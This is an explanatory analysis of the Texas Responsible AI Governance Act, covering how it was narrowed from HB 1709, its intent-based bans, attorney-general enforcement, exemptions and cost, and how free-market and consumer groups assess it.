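# How supporters and critics read the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, and its place in the national fight over state AI laws

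## What was cut from the first bill and what became law

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, took effect on January 1, 2026. Free-market groups disagree over whether it is a light-touch model for other states or still too much regulation. Consumer advocates object that legislators took protections out of the bill before passing it.

Both arguments depend on how two bills with the same name differ. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed the first, HB 1709, on December 23, 2024, and it never got out of committee. On March 14, 2025, he filed a much narrower bill, HB 149, which became law ("the Act"). Summaries published between those two events can mislead. On May 23, 2025, the day of the Senate vote, The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) still reported that the bill would restrict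 using AI to limit access to political content, a rule the House had deleted a month earlier.

### What HB 1709 would have required

Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, filed as HB 1709, borrowed heavily from Colorado's 2024 AI law, Pluribus News reported. It centered on high-risk AI systems, defined as those that were a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision". Consequential decisions were those with a material or legal effect on a person's access to things like a job, a loan, housing, insurance, medical care or parole. The bill defined a substantial factor narrowly, as one that decision-makers considered, that was likely to change the outcome, and that weighed more than any other factor. A résumé score that a recruiter treated as one input among several might well have fallen outside that definition.

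For systems inside the category, the bill set out a long list of duties:

- Developers (who build or substantially modify a system), distributors (who make someone else's system available on the market) and deployers (who put it to use) all owed consumers reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The bill defined that as discrimination already unlawful under state or federal law, arising from a system in use.
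- Developers had to give deployers a written report on the system's limitations, performance, training data and discrimination risks.
- Deployers had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any substantial modification.
- Consumers had to be told that they were dealing with an AI system, what decision it might make about them, which factors it would use and how people and software shared the work.
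- A consumer could appeal a decision that harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and could demand an explanation of the system's role.

The Act contains none of these duties. It also leaves out three other parts of the first bill: people's right to know whether a company uses their personal data in an AI system, their right to opt out of the sale of that data for AI, and a workforce training grant program.

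A few deletions widened the law, though. HB 1709 exempted small businesses, as the federal Small Business Administration defines them, and, on certain conditions, developers of open-source systems. The Act has neither exemption, and it covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. It therefore applies to more companies than the first bill would have, but requires much less of each. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon called the result "business friendly" in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*.

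### From filing to signature

Capriglione removed the high-risk framework when he rewrote the bill in March 2025, after criticism from business and free-market groups. He kept the consumer's right of appeal but added a ban on "political viewpoint discrimination" by AI systems. Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University told Pluribus News that the ban was "surprising and disappointing" because the Supreme Court had more or less rejected such rules on content moderation.

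The House removed both provisions in April. The House committee version dropped the appeal right and a ban on AI systems that intentionally use deceptive trade practices, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. The full House replaced the political-viewpoint ban with a single sentence about constitutional rights. The dates below come from LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *TX HB149*.

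| Date (2025) | Step | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| March 14 | Capriglione files HB 149 | High-risk duties gone; political-viewpoint ban added |
| April 2 | House committee approves a substitute | Appeal right dropped; private lawsuits ruled out; insurer exemption added |
| April 23 | House passes the bill, 146–3 | Constitutional-rights ban in place of the political-viewpoint ban |
| May 20 | Senate committee approves its own substitute, 11–0 | Bank exemption and health-care disclosure added |
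| May 23 | Senate passes the bill, 31–0 | Hospital districts and universities exempted from some government rules |
| May 30 | House accepts the Senate's changes, 121–17 | None |
| June 22 | Governor signs | None |

Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill with a message on what state agencies should do if federal law later barred states from enforcing AI rules. Chapter 552 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*, which now contains the act's bans and penalties, shows no amendments since.

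### The bans, and the intent each one requires

In the enrolled text of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, the final version both chambers of the Legislature approved, nearly every ban depends on what the developer or deployer meant to do.

| Banned conduct | Whom the ban binds | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Inciting or encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime | Anyone who develops or deploys the system | "Intentionally aims" |
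| Impairing a person's rights under the US Constitution | Anyone who develops or deploys the system | "Sole intent" |
| Unlawful discrimination against a protected class | Anyone who develops or deploys the system, with carve-outs for insurers and banks | "Intent" |
| Producing or distributing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes | Anyone who develops or distributes the system | "Sole intent" |
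| Sexual text conversations in which the system imitates a child | Anyone who develops or distributes the system | "Intentionally" |
| Social scoring that leads to unfair treatment or infringes rights | Government entities | "Intent" to assign a score |
| Identifying a specific person from biometric data or images gathered online, without consent, where this infringes the person's rights | Government entities | "Purpose" of identifying the person |

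Sole intent is harder to prove than intent because the state has to rule out any other aim. The developer of a general-purpose image generator has many other aims, so it would seem to be outside the ban even if users regularly produce illegal images with the system. HB 1709 took nearly the opposite approach and would have prohibited any system "capable of producing" such images. Under the House committee's version, courts would have had to consider marketing materials and terms of use when deciding sole intent, but the enrolled text has no such guidance.

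The constitutional-rights ban looks even narrower. Most rights in the US Constitution limit governments, not private companies, and the Act adds that the section does not "create or expand" any of them. The ban also covers only systems whose sole purpose is to violate those rights, which probably describes few commercial products, if any.

HB 1709's manipulation provision covered deceptive techniques with "the objective or the effect" of distorting someone's behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. The Act removed the reference to effect. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user to attempt suicide, but nobody designed or deployed it to do so, the ban may not apply, because it requires an intentional aim.

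The most disputed sentence in the Act states that "a disparate impact is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to ..." A disparate impact is a markedly worse outcome for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. If a hiring tool trained on a company's old records rejected far more women than men, the attorney general could use those numbers as evidence but could not win on them alone. The case would need something else, such as internal messages showing that the company knew what the tool did and wanted it. The sentence applies only "for purposes of this section", so it does not change the tests in other civil-rights laws.

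### Government duties, and where they reach companies

When HB 149 passed the House, *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (TCAI, 2025) described the bill's key elements as largely limited to systems that government agencies develop or deploy. This is right about social scoring and mostly right about biometric identification, both of which HB 1709 would have restricted for everyone. It understates the reach of the other provisions, since five of the seven bans in the table bind private companies.

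Disclosure is mainly a government duty. An agency that offers an AI system for consumers to interact with must tell them in plain language that it is AI, even if this would be obvious to a reasonable person. A private company running a customer-service chatbot has no such duty under the Act.

Health care is the exception, because a provider that uses AI in relation to a service or treatment must tell the patient by the date treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The version the House passed mentioned health care only as a setting where the notice could go on a patient's forms, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). The separate duty on providers first appears in the Senate committee's version of Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025). The wording doesn't limit this duty to public hospitals, so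 it appears to cover private doctors as well.

The Act also applies to companies through its biometric section, because a violation of Texas's existing biometric privacy law counts as a violation of the Act. That older law requires notice and consent before anyone captures a fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan for a commercial purpose. The Act loosens it for AI developers, who may now train systems on such data without notice or consent unless the system is for identifying a specific individual. But the Act also clarifies that having a photo online does not count as consent unless the person in the photo put it there.

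### The late exemptions

Insurers are exempt from the discrimination ban when they provide insurance services, as long as existing insurance statutes on unfair discrimination or unfair practices apply to them. The exemption also covers developers of the AI systems insurers use. It was already in the House text, although the Texas Civil Justice League (TCJL) credited the Senate committee with it. The Senate committee added the clause for banks, under which a federally insured institution complies with the discrimination section if it complies with all state and federal banking laws.

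The last change was a Texas Senate floor amendment that excluded hospital districts and public universities from the definition of "governmental entity". This frees them from the government rules on social scoring and biometric identification. It is less clear whether they are also free from the disclosure rules, because that section uses a different term, "governmental agency", which the Act does not define.

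### How enforcement works

Only the attorney general can enforce the bans and disclosure duties, apart from some follow-up penalties by licensing agencies. The Act gives no private right of action, meaning that a person harmed by a violation cannot sue under it. The process has five steps:

1. A consumer files a complaint through the attorney general's website. The Act defines a consumer as a Texas resident acting in an individual or household context and excludes people acting in an employment context, so it is doubtful whether a rejected job applicant qualifies.
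2. The attorney general may then issue a civil investigative demand, which is a legal order to hand over information before any lawsuit. It can cover the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, performance metrics, known limitations and safeguards. HB 1709 would have allowed a demand on "reasonable cause" alone, while the Act ties this power to a complaint.
3. If the attorney general concludes that someone has violated the Act, the next step is a written notice naming the provisions at issue.
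4. The recipient has 60 days to cure the violation, twice what HB 1709 allowed. To avoid a lawsuit, it has to fix the problem, document the fix, change its internal policies where necessary and confirm all this in writing. The House version would also have required it to tell the person who complained, where feasible, but the Senate took that out.
5. If there is no cure, the attorney general may sue for civil penalties, an injunction and costs.

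Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation a court finds curable, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it finds uncurable. Continuing violations carry penalties of $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The Act does not define "uncurable", so courts will have to decide which violations fall in the higher range. The Act reduced fines most at the bottom of the scale, where HB 1709 would have imposed $50,000 to $100,000 for failing to cure an ordinary breach. If a court finds a violation and the attorney general recommends further action, a licensing agency may also suspend or revoke the violator's license and impose up to $100,000 more.

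A defendant is not liable if someone else used its system in a prohibited way, or if it discovered the violation itself through user feedback, adversarial testing or state agency guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or with a similar recognized framework. Following the NIST framework is therefore not a defense unless the company also found the violation through its own review.

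One line in this part of the Act seems to be left over from HB 1709, which imposed a duty of reasonable care. The line presumes, until the state proves otherwise, that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", but no section of the chapter still requires reasonable care.

The Act set a deadline of September 1, 2026, for the complaint page. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, says on its blog that the page is live, but that is weak evidence.

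Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI on October 23, 2026, under laws other than the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) lists two counts, one under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and one under a children's online safety law. Paxton alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT promotes self-harm and that OpenAI falsely represents it as safe. The self-harm allegation overlaps with the AI law's ban on incitement, but that ban would require proof of intent, while a deception claim depends on what the company told the public. Paxton had already used consumer protection law against Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox, as Klibanoff (2026) noted in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*. The newly elected attorney general, who will soon replace him, has pledged more industry regulation and consumer protection, according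 to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*.

### The sandbox, the council and local rules

The Act also creates a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the licenses they would otherwise need. The Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, runs the sandbox and receives quarterly reports from participants. The state cannot waive the Act's own bans for these companies.

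A seven-member Texas Artificial Intelligence Council studies AI and advises the legislature. HB 1709 would have let its version of the council adopt rules, including standards for ethical AI development, but the Act bars the council from issuing anything binding.

The Act preempts (overrides) any local rule on the use of AI systems, so cities and counties cannot fill the gaps it leaves. HB 1709 would have preempted only local rules on high-risk systems. State agencies can put off any duty the Act gives them in a year when the legislature has not specifically funded it.

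## Industry and free-market groups: a light-touch model or still too much regulation

A coalition of free-market groups opposed TRAIGA before the 2025 legislative session began. In a letter to lawmakers, published online as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, they objected that the draft copied "interventionist policies" from California and Colorado and would impose compliance costs on Texas companies. Capriglione's March 2025 rewrite addressed much of that complaint, but business and free-market groups then disagreed about whether he had cut enough.

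### The favorable reading

The most committed supporter was the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank in Austin. In its press release *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149 Out of the Texas House*, David Dunmoyer, who runs the foundation's technology campaign, called the bill a "responsible, light touch framework" with "clear rules of the road" for businesses. The foundation also praised the sandbox and the protection from expensive lawsuits.

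Dunmoyer mainly argued, The Texas Tribune reported, that the bill focuses on outcomes. It bars AI systems from doing certain things and otherwise lets companies build them as they like. Capriglione drew the same contrast after the signing, telling Texas Scorecard that the law avoids "over-regulating the technical inputs" of AI. For example, if a landlord used an AI tool that effectively decided who got an apartment, HB 1709 would have required an impact assessment every year, even if the tool had never treated anyone unfairly. The Act doesn't require the landlord to file any paperwork.

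Most of the bans, though, depend on what a company meant to do, so "outcomes" isn't quite the right word. If the tool turned away qualified tenants by accident, the landlord would not have broken the Act, despite the bad outcome. The law is therefore even lighter on businesses than Dunmoyer's description suggests.

Dunmoyer also told the Tribune that the bill favors "compliance rather than punishment" and protects companies from a "litigious hellscape". The text supports this, since it rules out private lawsuits under the Act and gives companies 60 days to fix a problem. But it doesn't appear to stop a rejected tenant, for example, from suing under existing housing law.

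Lawyers who advise companies mostly shared this view of the burden. In *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas*, the employer-side firm Fisher Phillips expected guardrails "without adding significant new burdens for employers." Robert Brown of the law firm Latham & Watkins told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the law would affect government agencies most and that its effect on private companies would be "more limited". In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *New Texas AI Law Seeks to Balance Safety, Innovation* also judged that the restrictions did not go far enough to stifle innovation. The law was less than three months old, so this judgment was more about its design than its results.

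In *AI Guardrails Can Be Pro-Innovation* (2026), Frank Corte, who served in the Texas House until 2011, offers the law as a model for Congress. He argues that Texas protects rights and privacy without sacrificing innovation. As evidence, he cites more than 400 data centers in the state, another 70 in development, and $3.5 billion in state and local tax revenue from the AI sector in 2023.

These figures are weak evidence of the Act's effects. The tax revenue predates it by more than two years, and companies choose data center sites for reasons such as land and power. At most, the figures suggest that the law hasn't visibly deterred investors. Corte also wrongly states that law enforcement is exempt from the ban on government use of biometric identification. That section of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* has no such exemption. The exceptions for investigating crime are in the older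 law on commercial use of biometric data.

The libertarian magazine Reason gave the rewrite more qualified praise. While the bill was pending in the Senate, Reason's *Texas Could Blow Its Shot at Leading the AI Revolution* credited lawmakers with having "course-corrected" by dropping audits and broad high-risk categories. It still objected to the cost, the new council and "heavy reporting mandates". The enrolled text does not seem to support the last complaint, since it requires no routine reports from companies outside the sandbox.

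### How the groups lined up

Witnesses at Texas legislative hearings can register for a bill, against it, or "on" it, meaning they take neither side. The Texas Legislature's House and Senate committee lists, both titled *Witness List HB 149* (2025), show three business or free-market groups in favor. Two of the three testified, and only the Texas Public Policy Foundation did so at both hearings.

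| Group | House committee, March 26 | Senate committee, May 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Public Policy Foundation | For | For |
| Cicero Action (policy advocacy) | For | Not listed |
| American Adjuster Association | Not listed | For, without testifying |
| Texas Association of Business | On | On |
| TechNet (technology companies) | On | On |
| Insurance Council of Texas | On | Not listed |
| Dallas Regional Chamber | On, without testifying | Not listed |
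| Clearview AI (facial recognition) | Not listed | On |
| Americans for Prosperity | Against | On, without testifying |
| LIBRE Initiative | Not listed | On, without testifying |

Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, was the only witness against the bill in March. Its technology analyst, Czerniawski (2025), told the House committee that the group applauded Capriglione for removing "many onerous and problematic provisions", but he asked members to oppose the bill, mainly because of its ban on political viewpoint discrimination. He argued that the ban would stop social media companies from using AI for some content moderation and would conflict with *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the US Supreme Court recognized platforms' editorial discretion.

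The House deleted that provision in April, and by May the group had changed its position to "on". The witness lists don't include reasons, but the deletion is the obvious explanation. The group may still have preferred another kind of law, since Czerniawski had recommended Utah's sandbox and "right to compute" bills, which limit how far a state can restrict computing.

The lists leave out some of the opposition. NetChoice, a technology trade group and a party to the Supreme Court case, submitted testimony against the bill to the House committee. It too objected to the rules on content moderation, and it feared that an unclear definition of "intent" would make developers liable for illegal outputs that users had prompted. The Act still doesn't define intent, but it addresses that fear by providing a defense when other people misuse a system. NetChoice's third objection, that Texas would add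 to a patchwork of state laws, applies to any state AI law, however light.

The state's main business lobby, the Texas Association of Business, seems to have accepted HB 149 without regarding it as a victory. Its list of major wins from the session, published on June 3, included investment in AI but not HB 149 (Texas Association of Business, 2025). Ten days later, *One of the Most Pro-Business Legislative Sessions in Texas History* (Texas Association of Business, 2025), by the association's president, Glenn Hamer, described more than a dozen measures by number but again left out HB 149, although Hamer had testified on it in both chambers. The governor had not yet signed HB 149, but Hamer celebrated a research tax credit that was also unsigned.

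### The cost, and who would spend it

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Pluribus News that the final bill was better than the first but "still represents excessive regulation of AI commerce and speech". He thought the federal government should handle these issues, and he predicted a court challenge. By then, the House had removed the provision most vulnerable to a challenge. Under the Act, courts also may not read its main chapter as imposing any requirement that harms free speech, which would make a broad First Amendment challenge harder.

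State Representative Brian Harrison, a Republican, told NY1 that the bill's "hyper regulatory approach" could put the United States at a disadvantage against China. Other opponents objected to the growth of state government. The most detailed version of that argument came from Texas Policy Research, a think tank that rates bills on limited-government principles. Its *HB 149* recommended a no vote unless legislators amended the bill, citing a cost of about $25 million over two years and 20 new state employees.

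Those numbers are correct. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) gives a final estimate of $24.9 million for the first two years and about $10.2 million a year after that. Twelve of the new employees would work for the attorney general and eight for the Department of Information Resources. The estimate assumes the legislature will provide the money, which the Act itself does not do.

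The breakdown is more awkward for the critics, because much of the money would go to the sandbox, which many of them like. From 2028 on, the Department of Information Resources would need about $4 million a year before employee benefits and overhead, mostly for that program. The attorney general would need a little over $5 million, including $4 million for outside experts to help investigate and litigate cases. The advisory council, which both Reason and Texas Policy Research wanted to restrain, adds nothing to the estimate because the board assumed existing resources would cover the council's administrative costs.

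Texas Policy Research got some details wrong. It stated that the House committee's version omitted the sandbox, but it also counted the staff who would run it. In March 2026, its *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* attributed much of the cost to creating the council.

Texas Policy Research's ten suggested amendments better show what would have satisfied this group of critics. Several also appear in Reason's article: an expiry or review date of 2030 for the council, a cap on its budget, and relief for small businesses and open-source developers. Texas Policy Research also wanted the legislature to review and reauthorize the enforcement powers within five years, which the enforcement chapter does not require. The group still opposed the law after it passed, and its paper *Texas AI Regulation and the Case for Federal Preemption* used the law as an example of why Congress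 should override state AI laws.

### The attorney general's discretion

Texas Policy Research worried that an advisory council would gradually turn into a regulator, but the Texas Civil Justice League, which campaigns to limit civil litigation, wanted a regulator, or at least a formal process in which officials and businesses worked out detailed standards together. It expected instead to get no rules, only "one-off lawsuits" against whichever company was the "villain of the week".

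TCJL said in *AI Regulatory Legislation Clears House Committee* that the bar on private lawsuits and the added defenses had improved the bill's enforcement sections, and that the duties had become much more specific since the first draft. But it worried that an elected official would decide what those duties meant, and it expected any attorney general, of either party, to use that power and then issue press releases about it.

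TCJL gave the example of an employer whose AI screening tool rejects an applicant because of the beliefs of a group the applicant belongs to. It feared that an ambitious attorney general could call this a violation of the applicant's First Amendment rights. The example fits the enrolled text poorly, because the ban on violating constitutional rights has a sole-intent test and would rarely if ever reach a private employer. If the group were religious, the rejection might well be unlawful discrimination, but existing employment law already covers that.

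TCJL also worried that Texas courts could not reach many foreign developers, so the Texas businesses using their systems would be "left holding the bag". The intent standard reduces this risk too. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system is responsible for its own purpose in using it and would not be liable solely because of the developer's hidden purpose.

The complaint about missing rules is stronger. No agency is responsible for explaining what "uncurable" means or how a company can show what it intended, and the council cannot issue anything binding. Courts could settle these questions over time, but the cure period, which makes the law more lenient, also slows that process. If most companies fix the problem after receiving a notice, few cases will reach a judge.

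Companies are most likely to encounter the law through an investigation. In *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, Ferraro and Saber (2025), lawyers at Crowell & Moring, point out that the attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand on the basis of a single complaint, which need not be sworn or verified, without reasonable suspicion or probable cause. They expect the law to subject many companies to review but few to punishment.

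Ferraro and Saber give the example of a Texas company that offers customers a language model built by an out-of-state developer. One Texan complains that the model censors speech in violation of the First Amendment. They conclude that the attorney general could then demand documents from both companies, even though the complaint would be very unlikely to succeed. They may slightly overstate this power, because the Act allows requests for information from "the person reported through the online mechanism". If the complaint named only the Texas company, the developer could argue that it was not covered. Many of the items the attorney general can request also call only for a "high-level description". But the list ends with any other relevant documentation "reasonably necessary" for the investigation, which gives the attorney general broad discretion.

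A company that has done nothing wrong could still face legal costs from an investigation. Texas Policy Research wanted to limit investigative demands to deployed systems suspected of causing actual harm or violations. The Act bars penalties over undeployed systems but does not bar investigations of them.

Ferraro and Saber advise companies to record what each system is for, follow a recognized risk framework, and prepare answers to questions the attorney general may ask. None of this is mandatory, but it resembles a lighter version of the paperwork in HB 1709, and a cautious company may do a fair amount of it. Large companies probably already have staff for this, so the burden would fall more heavily on the small firms that Texas Policy Research wanted to exempt.

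The concern about discretion also has some basis in practice. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes Attorney General Ken Paxton as an "aggressive enforcer" of consumer protection and privacy laws against AI companies. But Paxton could use those laws before the Act existed, so the Act adds less to his office's practical power than TCJL's warnings might suggest.

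### What 5,000 wrongful denials could cost

TCJL also warned that penalties for each violation could "stack up". Capriglione himself told the IAPP that if an insurer's AI tool wrongly denied coverage to 5,000 homeowners, the insurer could be liable for every denial. At $80,000 to $200,000 per violation, the total would be $400 million to $1 billion. He compared this liability to Illinois's biometric privacy law before 2024, when companies could owe damages for each scan of a person's face or fingerprint.

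In the case Capriglione described, the company would likely owe none of that total under the Act. The insurer exemption would normally take it out of the discrimination ban, and none of the other bans covers a wrongful denial of coverage.

A tenant-screening service, which has no exemption, would not break the law merely by wrongly rejecting 5,000 renters. Even if the rejections fell more heavily on one group, that alone would not prove intent to discriminate. The service would also have 60 days to fix any violation before a lawsuit. Capriglione stressed this to the IAPP, saying that companies will avoid penalties "as long as they fix the problem".

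If the service did intend to discriminate and failed to fix the violation, the penalty would still depend on whether a court considers the violation curable and what counts as one violation. The Act leaves both questions open. Reopening the applications might cure the violation, but perhaps not for a renter who lost an apartment to someone else. Capriglione counts each denial as a violation, but the Act prohibits developing or deploying a *system* with unlawful intent, so a court could treat all the denials as a single violation.

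| | Each denial counts as a violation | The deployment counts as one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Curable, but the company did not cure it | $50 million to $60 million | $10,000 to $12,000 |
| Uncurable | $400 million to $1 billion | $80,000 to $200,000 |

Continuing violations would add as much as $40,000 a day. The fear of a ruinous fine looks unfounded for a company that makes an honest mistake, but a company accused of deliberate discrimination faces possible fines from $10,000 to $1 billion. That range is hard to reconcile with Dunmoyer's "clear rules of the road".

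### Texas and the "AI Terrible Ten"

Texas Policy Research, a critic of the Act, wrote in March 2026 that a new national ranking of bad AI policies, the American Consumer Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten*, echoed its concerns. The group said HB 149's "inclusion" showed how well-intentioned laws can add to a fragmented system. The ranking's summary gives this claim little support, because none of its examples come from Texas. It lists one or two of the worst examples in each of ten categories, with Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination at the top and others from Hawaii, New York, California, Florida, Nevada, Arkansas and Michigan.

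According to Texas Policy Research, the full report discusses TRAIGA as part of a wider trend and notes that lawmakers revised the original bill. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, a companion article to the report, mentions Texas only as one of several states that "pushed Colorado's model". That description fits HB 1709 but not the Act.

The ranking does not vindicate the Act's supporters either. The states its summary praises are Montana and Utah. The companion article recommends right-to-compute laws like Montana's, which let a state restrict computing only narrowly and for a compelling reason. It also recommends that legislators start with existing consumer protection and civil-rights laws. The Act's discrimination ban adds little for anyone who takes that view, because it covers only discrimination that state or federal law already prohibits.

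## Consumer and civil-rights advocates: the protections that were lost

Consumer advocates think the Act does too little. An AI system can discriminate without anyone intending it to, but the Act bans only intentional discrimination. People harmed by a violation also cannot sue under it. The job applicants, tenants and borrowers HB 1709 was meant to protect therefore gain little from the law that replaced it.

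Different groups made different parts of this argument while commenting on different versions of the bill, and most of them also liked something in the version they reviewed.

### What advocates said, and about which version

Capriglione released a draft bill in 2024, before filing HB 1709. In Consumer Reports' *statement on the unveiling of a draft Texas artificial intelligence bill*, policy analyst Grace Gedye welcomed the draft's attention to algorithmic discrimination and its bans on some uses of AI. She also wanted it strengthened so that Texans would get "the information they need" when AI helped decide whether they got a loan or an apartment, or what they paid for insurance. The statement predates HB 149, but it shows that Consumer Reports wanted more than the draft offered, and the legislature went on to enact much less.

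The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, responded to the version of HB 149 that Capriglione filed in March 2025. In *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), it said he had "scrapped" the duty of reasonable care and replaced "substantial protections" with a brief section on intentional discrimination. It also predicted that intent would be "very hard to prove" under the bill's ban on encouraging self-harm or crime.

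Three months later, the coalition called the signing a "historic moment" in *Gov. Abbott signs Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA) into law* (2025). These positions are compatible, because the praise was largely for a Republican-led state passing a broad AI law at all, while Congress was considering a ban on enforcing such laws. But the coalition also praised the new law for prohibiting manipulative deceptive trade practices, even though the House committee had removed that ban in April.

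Kevin Welch, president of the digital-rights group EFF-Austin, was commenting on a version of the bill much closer to the final text when he told The Texas Tribune in May 2025 that it rightly focused on "real harms" instead of science-fiction scenarios. But he objected to how it would be enforced, saying that laws like this often end up as "a lot of nice words and sentiments" and need private lawsuits to make them effective.

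Texas Appleseed, a public-interest group, had a narrower concern about the sandbox. Ann Baddour, who directs its work on fair financial services, told the Senate committee that the group did not necessarily oppose HB 149, according to a Texas Scorecard report republished by The Dallas Express. She worried that harmful practices there would be hard to spot "until after they've had negative impacts", and suggested letting the new AI council examine participants. The Act did not give the council that power, so officials will depend heavily on what companies tell them in quarterly reports.

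Consumer and civil-rights groups submitted no written comments for the first House hearing. The Texas House of Representatives' *Compilation of Public Comments* (2025) contains four comments, from a market-research association, a health-technology group, a software trade group and a private citizen. The compilation covers only that hearing, so the groups' absence doesn't show that they were satisfied.

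### Why the intent standard matters

Legislators knew that AI can discriminate by accident. The Texas Legislature's analysis of the House committee version cited testimony that unchecked systems "may inadvertently" perpetuate bias. Critics often assume that most AI discrimination is unintended. This is plausible, because a model can learn a pattern from old records without anyone choosing it. However, the analysis includes no figures on how often this happens.

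The Act covers only intentional discrimination. Ackie, Flores and colleagues (2025), lawyers at the employment firm Littler, write in *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* that legislators chose this deliberately, to guard against discrimination without penalizing companies that discriminate by accident.

A rejected applicant loses the job whether or not the company meant to discriminate, although there is a reasonable case for requiring intent. A company cannot foresee every pattern a model might learn, and the threat of large fines for unintended discrimination could discourage it from using tools that are fairer than the people they replace.

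Under this standard, a company could also violate the ban without discriminating against anyone, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon pointed out. An employer that set up a tool to reject older applicants could break the Act even if the tool failed to do so, while an employer whose tool rejected them by accident would not break it.

Courts might soften the intent standard. Driscoll (2026) notes in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* that the Act's instruction to construe its provisions broadly to protect the public is in tension with its sentence on disparate impact. Driscoll expects the first case about biased outcomes to force courts to reconcile the two. The specific sentence will probably prevail over the general instruction, but a judge could still take a broad view of what counts as evidence of intent.

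### A hiring tool that passes one group half as often

Suppose a large private employer uses an AI tool to screen 1,000 job applicants from each of two groups. The tool passes 600 people from the first group and 300 from the second. Nobody at the employer or the developer intended this difference.

The pass rates are 60% and 30%, so the second group passes half as often as the first. Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that a ratio below four-fifths suggests a disparate impact. The tool would have had to pass 480 people from the second group to reach that ratio. Chance does not plausibly explain the 30-point gap, because random variation would typically produce a gap of about two percentage points if the tool treated both groups alike.

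Under federal employment law, an employer can defend a disparate impact by showing that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win if they show that the employer refused to adopt an equally good alternative with less discriminatory effects.

The table assumes that the tool's score was the main factor in each decision, which would have made the tool a high-risk system under HB 1709.

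| | Under HB 1709 | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the tool | Adopt a risk policy and assess the tool's impact | No duty |
| Telling applicants about the tool | Required | Not required |
| Preventing unintended discrimination | Reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks | No duty |
| Discovering that the tool has discriminated | Notify a state agency in writing | No duty |
| What the attorney general would need to show | That the employer neglected one of these duties | That the employer intended to discriminate |

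HB 1709 would have required the employer to look for the problem, and an impact assessment would probably have revealed a gap this large. That would not have guaranteed the second group a better result. The bill covered only discrimination that was already illegal, so an employer with a good business justification for the tool might have kept using it.

The Act is harder to apply if the employer discovers the gap and keeps using the tool anyway. Under HB 1709, the risk would have counted as known, and the employer would have struggled to show reasonable care. The Act does not define intent. In constitutional cases, the US Supreme Court has required proof that officials acted "because of" a harmful effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. If Texas courts adopted that test, an employer that kept the tool because it was cheap might not violate the Act, although the decision could be evidence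 against the employer.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers hiring. Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote that it does not protect job applicants, while Driscoll warns law firms that the discrimination ban applies when they screen job candidates. The ban's wording supports Driscoll's reading, because it protects any "protected class" and doesn't mention consumers.

Even if the ban covers hiring, a rejected applicant may not count as a "consumer" entitled to file the complaint that starts an investigation. A separate law might help because it requires the attorney general to take AI complaints from any "person" (Texas Government Code section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page*). It is unclear whether such a complaint would allow the attorney general to demand documents under the Act.

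### Whether existing civil-rights law fills the gap

One reply to the critics is that the Act does not change other civil-rights laws. Applicants in the second group could still bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act or Texas employment law, and could sue the employer themselves after filing a complaint with the relevant agency.

This reply has weakened since 2025 because the federal government has largely stopped enforcing that part of the law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates job discrimination, moved to close pending complaints based on disparate impact. The president cannot repeal Title VII by executive order, so applicants can still sue, but they are much less likely to get a free federal investigation.

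HB 1709 would have given Texas its own grounds to act, whatever federal agencies did. But the state might not have used them, because enforcement would have depended on an attorney general willing to bring such cases.

Existing law also does little to help applicants discover the problem. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, but someone would need the results for all 2,000 people, which the employer has, to learn that the tool passed one group twice as often as the other. An applicant who doesn't know that software was involved may never think to ask. HB 1709's notices would have told applicants about the tool, and its impact assessments would have created records for investigators to request. These seem to be the most important protections that the legislature removed.

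Texas adopted some of these duties for its own government. According to Ackie and colleagues, SB 1964, another 2025 law, requires state agencies and local governments to tell people when an AI system is used in a decision about them and to conduct impact assessments. They think these requirements could cover employment decisions. If so, a city that used the hiring tool would have to assess it and notify applicants, but a private company would not.

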